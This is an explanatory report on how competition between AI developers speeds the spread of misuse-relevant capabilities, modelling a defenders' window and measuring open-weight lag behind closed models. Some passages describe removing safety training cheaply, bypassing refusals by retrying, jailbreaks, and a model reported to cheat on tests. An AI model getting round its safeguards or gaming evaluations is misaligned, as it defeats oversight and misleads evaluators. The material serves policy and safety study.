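# How competition between AI developers speeds the spread of capabilities open to misuse, through release, imitation and theft

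## How a dangerous capability spreads, and why the time it takes matters

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which means running an enormous quantity of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the numbers until the model works well. Training a leading model is expensive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a reported figure of up to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. But copying the finished file is cheap, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

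A model has a misuse-relevant capability if it can do something that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as planning work with pathogens or writing exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack). These capabilities usually appear first in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, because they need high general performance and only a few developers can pay for it. But Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3, and similar biology tools could help a weapons project without coming near the frontier.

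### What publishing the weights gives up

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer. Everyone else uses it through a service the developer controls, either a chat website or an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can guard against misuse with trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious use, and account bans.

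An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Filters, monitoring and bans are not part of the weights, so a user running their own copy can avoid them. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but a little further training removes it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open weights, cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Often even this retraining is unnecessary. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

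A developer also cannot recall model weights once it has published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI published the weights of the other model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, the company could have taken down its own copy but not the copies other people had already downloaded.

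A more dramatic withdrawal followed a US export-control order on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company could comply only by switching both off for every customer. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, and customers were due to get Fable 5 back the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic thought the order unjustified, and perhaps it was. But no order could have withdrawn the models if thousands of people had already downloaded them to their own machines.

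Closed models are still not safe. Anthropic understood the government's worry about Fable 5 to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. In the same statement, Anthropic conceded that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to monitor usage closely enough to shut down those that worked, which only someone who controls access to the model can do.

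Open weights also have benefits, some of them for defenders. A firm can run the model on its own machines and keep sensitive data in-house, and NTIA notes that security researchers have built threat-detection tools on open models for this reason. Independent researchers can also examine how the model works. The harm to weigh against these benefits is what an attacker can do with the published model that search engines, existing hacking tools and closed models didn't already allow.

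### The defenders' window

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is extremely good at spotting flaws in software. The software's maintainers can use the model to find and fix flaws, but criminals can use it to find the same flaws and break in. If both groups get the model on the same day, the criminals have the easier job, because they need only one flaw while the maintainers have to deal with all of them. The obvious solution is to give the maintainers access first.

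In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, in a repeat of an experiment in which its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave the model to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic, 2026). The company expected the head start to be temporary. Two months later, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

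That head start is the defenders' window, the time from a capability's first appearance in a restricted model until people can use it without effective safeguards. Pilz and colleagues argued in 2023 that society's ability to limit the harm "hinges on" the time between a leading developer discovering a dangerous capability and malicious actors gaining access to it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that this time can also be used to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination gets harder.

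The closest published concept to the defenders' window is the "adaptation buffer" that Helen Toner proposes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Her buffer can start earlier, once people can clearly forecast that a capability is coming, and she counts better forecasting as one of two ways to lengthen it (the other is delaying wide availability). The defenders' window starts only when the capability exists, which makes the window easier to date but leaves out any preparation that a good forecast allowed.

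Why should the window close at all, if the developer keeps its weights locked up and nobody copies them? Because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* that an investment of *i* dollars buys at time *t* as

*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*), with *f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*).

The function *f* combines the price of chips, which falls over time, with the efficiency of training methods, which rises. If a dangerous capability appears at performance *p*\*, the investment needed to reach *p*\* shrinks every year, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spender reach higher performance than before (the performance effect), so the leader may stay ahead and have a stronger model for defense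 while the old capability spreads.

Toner concludes that a policy of keeping track of whichever developers are at the frontier is feasible, since they are few and need huge computing clusters. Keeping a given capability from everyone indefinitely would take ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail. Delay is achievable, and its value depends on how quickly defenders can use the extra time.

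In software, defenders can act fairly quickly, but not instantly. Someone has to verify each flaw, report it, write the fix and get people to install it. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's findings in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. The disclosure timetable the team followed ran up to 135 days, which is longer than a four-month window. Biology looks worse, because vaccines and protective stockpiles take years. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that even a much stronger model could reliably find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had helped design. But defenders have options besides patches and cures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that prevent the dangerous use, measures that block or soften the initial harm, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. Screening orders for synthetic DNA,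 for instance, is a preventive measure that doesn't depend on having a cure.

The window differs from the lag, which is the number of months since the best closed models were as capable as the best open-weight model is now. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026. The longer figure came from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The lag can be measured only for levels of ability that open models have already reached, whereas the window concerns one particular capability. The window may start while the model is still unreleased, and it may end with a theft that a comparison of release dates would not show. The institute cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

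### Release, imitation and theft

There are three routes by which the capability gets out. The original developer may publish the weights. Another developer may build a model that can do the same and release that. Or someone may leak or steal the original file. Count the months from the day the capability first appears in a restricted model, and call the three arrival dates *R*, *F* and *L*. The length of the window is then

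*W* = min(*R*, *F*, *L*).

Only the earliest arrival matters, and a route that never delivers the capability is treated as infinitely late. A rival's closed service with no working safeguards also counts as an arrival under *F*, although someone could still shut it down. A jailbreak that unlocked the whole capability in the original closed model would also open a gap until the developer closed it.

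The typical imitator is a fast follower, a developer that reaches a rival's level soon afterwards and at lower cost by building on what the rival showed or produced. Its arrival date is *F* = *C* + *H*, where *C* is the time it needs to build a model with the capability and *H* is the time it holds that model back before releasing it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, shortens *C*, so the follower has something to release sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as having a "student" imitate a more powerful "teacher". Distillation alone does not close the window, because a distilled model that stays on the follower's own servers behind good filters puts the capability in only one more company's hands.

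The effect of a theft also depends on what the thief does with the weights. If the thief posts them on a public site, *L* has arrived and the effect is much the same as publication. If an intelligence service steals them and keeps them secret, only one more actor has them, rather than thousands. That actor may be the most capable adversary the defenders have, so the loss can be grave, but ordinary criminals are no better off. A secret theft can still shorten the window indirectly if the state hands the weights to a domestic developer (which reduces *C*) or loses control of them itself. How likely any of this is depends partly on how well the developer guards its weights. RAND, an American research organisation, grades this protection from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, according to the strength of attacker it can withstand.

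An invented example shows how the routes combine. A developer trains a model that writes exploits and plans to publish the weights after 18 months. A follower needs 7 months to match it and would wait 2 more before publishing, so *F* is 9. Any public leak would come at month 24. The window, *W*, is therefore 9 months. If the developer loses customers and brings its release forward to month 12, *W* stays at 9, however reckless the move looks, because the follower still publishes first. Suppose instead that the developer keeps to its plan and the follower distils the developer's model, cutting its building time from 7 months to 4. *F* and *W* both fall to 6, and defenders lose a third of their time. Under the original schedule, a law that stopped the follower completely would lengthen the window only from 9 months to 18, because the developer would then publish the weights itself.

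Real arrival dates are uncertain, which shortens the expected window. If two followers work independently and each is equally likely to release at month 6 or month 12, each arrives at month 9 on average. But the chance that at least one releases at month 6 is three in four, so the expected window is 7.5 months. With four such followers it falls to about 6.4 months, even though none of them has become faster. The effect is weaker for followers who all distil the same model, because their release dates are not independent. Averaging each route separately and then taking the smallest average therefore tends to overstate the time defenders have.

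### Where competition could act

Competition could plausibly shorten all of these terms. A developer that is losing users has a reason to publish weights to win them back, and a follower has a reason to release a finished model promptly, so *R* and *H* both shrink. Copying a rival's results is cheaper than repeating its research, and distillation becomes more attractive the more the market pays for being nearly as good, which shrinks *C*. Security costs money and slows researchers down, so a company in a hurry may put it off, which brings *L* closer. But competition can also slow the spread by encouraging secrecy. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023, and they attribute such secrecy partly to competitive advantage. A firm with a lead to protect also has reasons to keep its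 weights closed. The access effect would continue even without competition.

The quantity to estimate is therefore the length the window would have had without competitive pressure, minus its actual length. In the invented example, the developer's hasty release adds nothing to that difference, even if its motive was competitive. The follower's distillation adds three months if competition caused the distillation.

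This suggests an order for the work. The first step is to measure the lag, which gives a rough date for *F* and a sense of scale. The next is to check each route separately, including those that left no public trace, and then calculate the window from the earliest one. After that comes the question of what defenders did with the time, since the length of the window doesn't show whether they used it to patch systems. Estimating the share due to competition comes later because it requires knowing which route came first. Export controls and other legal brakes come last for the same reason, since slowing a route that would not have come first gives defenders no extra time.

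## Measuring how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

The lag is a difference between two dates. To find it, an evaluator chooses a capability and a set of tasks that test it, then runs open and closed models on those tasks under the same conditions. The evaluator takes the best open-weight model's score, looks for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the closed model's release date from the open one's. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the formula. For an open model released on date *D* with score *S*,

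gap = *D* − *T*,

where *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model reached *S* or better.

The lag is measured in time, so it doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, scored 51 on the general index yaroslavvb uses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. If closed models start improving faster and the lag stays the same, the gap in ability will widen.

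The measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted a lag of 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out, and 93 days a month later, though the model had not changed. The lag is smallest on the day of an open release and then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so anyone using a published figure should check the date on which it was measured. A model's weights can also come out after its launch, and the later date is the one that matters for people who want to run the model without safeguards. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026 but delayed the weights for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

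Some evaluators use one test and others combine many. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines them with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring human exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

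CAISI estimates model abilities and task difficulties together, choosing the values that best explain all the results. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it ten times out of eleven. The method makes good use of overlapping tests, but because it gives each model a single ability, it assumes that models rank in the same order on every kind of task. An open model that is unusually good at one dangerous kind of task would not fit that assumption.

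### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. Edwards and Emberson repeated the measurement for Epoch in May 2026 and found that the average lag since January was four months (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026).

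The gap went from about 7 index points to 8, but the two figures aren't on the same scale, because Epoch evidently re-estimated the index in between. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the table behind the October figure and 147.3 in the later one, while GPT-5 (at its medium setting) scored 150 in both.

The score of any single model is uncertain too. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scores 151.6 points in Epoch AI's 2026 table. GPT-5 had fallen just short of that in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed it on 18 November, which makes the lag five months. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom, GPT-5 would already have beaten it, and the lag would be over eight months. At the top, it would have been ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, released only six weeks earlier. This range probably overstates the uncertainty in the lag, since the other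 models' margins also lean upward and a shared error cancels out in a comparison. Still, noise could easily produce the increase from three months to four.

CAISI found a longer lag. It fitted results from 15 benchmarks across 35 models and found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. The lag is longer still on benchmarks with private questions. In 2026, open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on eight such benchmarks, and by 4 to 6 months on nine with public questions.

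All of these figures concern the largest open models, which need expensive hardware; CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. People willing to rent servers get the capability earlier.

### Hacking ability, with GLM-5.2 worked through

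The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in two ways in July 2026. It began with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI had released those on 5 February, so

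16 June 2026 − 5 February 2026 = 131 days ≈ 4.3 months.

The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending up about where Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, so

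16 June 2026 − 24 November 2025 = 204 days ≈ 6.7 months.

These two sums are the source of AISI's published range of 4 to 7 months.

Both ends of the estimated lag have weaknesses as a guide for defenders. AISI puts more trust in the short tasks because it has many more of them than cyber ranges. But only eight are at expert level, where the serious danger lies, so each one changes a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. The cyber range looks more like a real attack, although it has no live defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also can't tell whether models stall there because they lack the skill for the next step or because they lose track of a long plan. If they lose track, an attacker might get further by writing better software around the model, and the longer estimate would overstate how much time defenders have.

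Open-weight models also cost less to run, which helps attackers. At advertised rates, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A thousand dollars would buy 11 full runs with Opus 4.6 or 21 with GLM-5.2. AISI compared models at equal numbers of tokens. At equal spending, the lag is probably somewhat shorter, since extra attempts sometimes succeed. However, extra attempts do not always make up for weaker performance. The same thousand dollars would buy 840 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time.

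Using different tasks, CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% when CAISI tested it later.

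The estimates for this one model spread widely:

| Who measured | What they tested | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
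| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 32-step cyber range | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from the model's developer, which had a commercial interest in the result. CAISI disputed that estimate because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test. The two government estimates for short hacking tasks agree, which is reassuring because the teams used different tests. But evaluation takes time, and NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, released the assessment on 17 July, a month after the weights became available for anyone to download.

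Studies of other models find similar lags for hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an open model from February 2026, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, based on the length of tasks, in hours of expert work, that models complete with a 50% success rate. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index built only from hacking benchmarks.

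### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models at hacking by 6 to 10 months. In mid-2026 it found a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI chose the 70 tasks so that it could compare old results with new ones, so this is the best evidence that the gap really narrowed, although AISI has not published the 2025 results in detail. The gap seems to have stopped narrowing since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it "has broadly held".

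The series measuring the gap in general ability contradict each other. In yaroslavvb's series, the gap peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, on both private and public tests.

Both turning points are DeepSeek model releases, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later. R1 was one of the first open models to work through problems at length before answering, and its release immediately shortened the lag. A trend line that starts at V3 will therefore tend to fall because it includes that drop, while one that starts at R1 begins with a short lag that has plenty of room to grow.

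The peak at V3 is also doubtful. The index behind it uses hard benchmarks from 2026, on which old models all score low, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of the 2023 models at the bottom is noisy. That index matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Epoch's scores from October 2025 put V3 well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat V3 on those scores came out in September 2024. By that measure, V3 was about three and a half months behind rather than nearly ten.

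Epoch estimated in 2024 that open models trailed by about a year, and later calculated an average of three months. The later average also covers 2024, so the difference must come largely from the method and is not good evidence of a steep decline. Raschka's figures for individual releases don't show a clear trend either: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026 (though Ergo was the best American open model, not the best overall).

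The lag can also appear to shrink because of how results are dated. The problem arises if an analyst records how long an open model took to match each level of ability that a closed model reached, and files each result under the closed model's date. For the closed models of two months ago, the only results available are those where an open model caught up within two months. Slower cases are missing because no open model has caught up yet, so the recent lag looks shorter than it is. The comparison of 17 benchmarks avoids this by filing each result under the *open* model's date, but this method does not directly measure how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

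Planners can reasonably assume that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability in 2026. The evidence that this lag will keep shrinking is much weaker.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Leaked test questions are the best-known problem. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. A much higher score on public tests than on private ones is a sign of this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, the unpublished test on which CAISI disputed Z.ai's claim, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

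Factors other than memorised answers could also explain why the lag looks longer on private tests than on public ones. PortBench involves a different sort of work, translating whole programs from one language to another, and top scores on SWE-Bench Verified are close to 90%, which leaves the best models little room to pull ahead. Private tests also have biases that make the lag look too long. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret from a Chinese developer often run its model through an outside hosting company, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. Some supposedly private tests have also been partly exposed to closed developers, whose models may then have passed them early. The true lag probably lies between the public and private figures.

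The lag can disappear when it is measured on a single public test. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) relates Z.ai's report that its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests, and Epoch's wider set of hacking benchmarks put it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

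A further difficulty is weak elicitation, which means failing to get out of a model what it can do. The effect can be larger than the lag itself. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours half the time. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. Task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth

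log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of apparent progress. (Rerunning only the failures exaggerates this a little, since a second try can help even without more tokens.) An evaluator who gave closed models the large budget and open models the small one could roughly triple the lag without noticing. Small things matter as well: CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The test for weak elicitation is to raise the budget, or try a better prompt, and see whether the result moves. AISI reran its closed comparison models with 50 million tokens per task and more tasks, and the same models remained the right match. It did not tune its setup to the open models, however, and thinks it slightly underestimates them as a result.

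Refusals cause a similar error in the opposite direction. A closed model that declines a hacking task scores zero on it, which makes the closed frontier look weaker, and the lag shorter, than it is. CAISI therefore tested the closed models with their outer filters switched off.

Models can also score points on a test without having the ability it measures. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, a security research firm. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Counting a single success is generous, but fair for attackers who can keep trying. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the same model reached correct answers by cheating in separate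 tests. An automatic marker that looks only at the final answer would count this as skill, so someone has to read through what the model did.

Closed models can exist for months before their release, and a lag calculated from release dates leaves those months out. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Measuring from the announcement adds almost four months to any lag that uses o3 as the closed match. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores even earlier with private models. The time defenders have to prepare starts from the earlier date, rather than from the release.

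An average lag can hide a sudden jump in one capability. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. If open models followed the closed trend at a steady distance of five months, they would need those five months plus another seven, a full year, to reach Mythos Preview's level. An average calculated before April 2026 would not have shown this. The delay would be shorter if open models could copy the jump itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 already had strong exploit-building abilities like those of Mythos Preview. Its authors work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their claim is compatible with a longer lag on an index that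 mixes exploit-building with other skills. For anyone worried about one particular capability, the results for that capability are more useful than the average.

None of these figures applies to biology. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than American models did. But the test measured only willingness to answer. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model could comply with every request and still be no help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Measuring the lag in biology would require tasks that test for such help, and a comparison that includes cheap specialised tools like AlphaFold, which may not follow the same timetable.

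## How to tell whether competition caused a release: the image generators of 2022

The lag shows how long an open model took to catch up with a closed one, but not why anyone published it. People often claim that a rival forced a developer to release. This implies that the developer released earlier, or with weaker safeguards, than it would have without the rival. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rival, so the evidence is always indirect.

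The dates are the easiest evidence to check. If a developer acted before its rival did, and before it heard of the rival's plans, the rival didn't cause the release. A release that came after a rival's proves little, because in a busy field almost every release follows somebody else's. The developer's statements from the time are more useful. A plan announced before the rival appeared is good evidence that competition didn't cause the release. Internal messages are better evidence than press releases, since a company hurrying to catch up will rarely admit it in public. Sometimes the developer also set a condition for release, such as better filters, and went ahead without meeting it, which suggests some kind of pressure. But another motive, such as a belief in openness or a need for revenue, might still have led to the same release at about the same time.

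### GPT-2 and its replication

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company worried about misuse of the larger versions and wanted to study the smaller ones first. By August, when it published the third size, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

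Two master's students at Brown University then published their own copy of the largest version, which OpenAI was still withholding. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that the copy cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The students had never worked on language models, and OpenAI had published little about how it cleaned its training text. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model, and got results close to OpenAI's on most tests. One reason they gave for publishing was that many others could easily do the same. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

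OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November. It had said in August, before the students published, that it expected to release the model within a few months, and in November it wrote that it was continuing with its original plan and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 therefore fails the test, even though the dates fit a forced release. One developer's restraint limits access only until somebody else can repeat the work and is willing to publish it. The replication made OpenAI's last months of restraint largely pointless, because anyone could already download a model of that size.

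### DALL-E 2 and its closed rivals

In 2022 several developers built models that turn a written description into a picture, and they made very different choices about who could use them.

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI previews DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users |
| 18 May | OpenAI begins admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist |
| May | Google describes Imagen and withholds it |
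| About 13 July | Midjourney opens its service to everyone |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting a million people to a paid beta of DALL-E 2 |
| 10 August | Stability AI gives Stable Diffusion to researchers |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes the weights |
| 28 September | OpenAI ends the DALL-E 2 waitlist |
| 20 October | Runway publishes Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| 24 November | Stability AI publishes the filtered version 2.0 |

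OpenAI's paid beta of DALL·E appears to have begun in July 2022. The original announcement, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), is dated 20 July, and an archived copy of the timeline from OpenAI (2022) also gives July. The current web page of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives June, which would put the beta before Midjourney opened.

Accounts of Midjourney's opening conflict too. The Decoder's *Midjourney* places it a week after OpenAI's beta, but Schultz (2022), in *A.I.-Generated Art*, already had an invitation to the open beta by 21 July. Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* reported that the service had opened on the Wednesday of the previous week, while OpenAI was still only planning to charge for DALL-E, so Midjourney probably opened no later than 13 July. The Decoder may have been describing the new version of the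 algorithm that Midjourney launched later that month.

Midjourney's opening probably did not cause OpenAI's paid beta, though the beta came about a week later. In *DALL•E 2*, a post published on the day of the April preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, already said he hoped to launch a product that summer. OpenAI had also surveyed its testers about prices before Midjourney's opening could have had much effect.

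The size of the July expansion is harder to explain by the earlier plan. At 1,000 people a week, a million invitations would have taken 19 years, and OpenAI now planned to send them within weeks. In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) said that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it became more confident in its safety system. To support the May expansion, the update reported that the system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or at most about 15 images in every 100,000. The July announcement described more accurate filters and a ban on uploading realistic faces but gave no new violation rate, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met its condition for admitting people faster, though it may well have.

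The end of the waitlist in September is a better candidate. It came 37 days after Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download. That day, *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (mjtsai, 2022) quoted a forum commenter who thought DALL-E had already "missed the boat". OpenAI credited stronger filters and new methods of detecting misuse, again without figures. Earlier that month it had also lifted the July ban on uploading faces, citing better detection. But DALL-E already had more than 1.5 million users, so dropping the waitlist was a smaller change than it sounds.

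Private messages show that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about Stability AI that week. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an email from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. On 1 October, three days after the waitlist ended, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. In another OpenAI message from the case, reprinted in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), the sender objects to getting something out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" because Stability was about to open-source a similar model.

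These messages are the best evidence from 2022 that a rival's plans put pressure on release decisions. But Altman's email concerns a language model, and OpenAI did not publish an open model of that kind until 2025. Neither message shows why the company opened DALL-E in September. I think it is plausible but unproven that competition hastened that step. Even if it did, it did not change the defenders' window, because DALL-E stayed behind OpenAI's filters and a model without them was already public.

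Google faced the same rivals and held back. According to Google Research's *Imagen*, human raters preferred the model's pictures to DALL-E 2's, and the model did better on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (7.27 against 10.39, where lower is better). Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, and said it would not release Imagen for public use without further safeguards. It was concerned about misuse and about the training data, which included LAION-400M, a collection of web images known to contain pornography and racist slurs. Competition evidently didn't make release unavoidable, at least for a company whose large advertising business allowed it to wait. But Google's caution did not lengthen the window, because Stability AI published anyway.

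### Why Stability AI published the weights

Almost nothing except the timing supports the claim that competition drove Stability AI to release Stable Diffusion. The company was a late entrant, which fits the claim, but it had no long-standing policy of caution to abandon. When it gave the model to researchers on 10 August, its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* already promised a public release soon, and the company roughly kept to that schedule.

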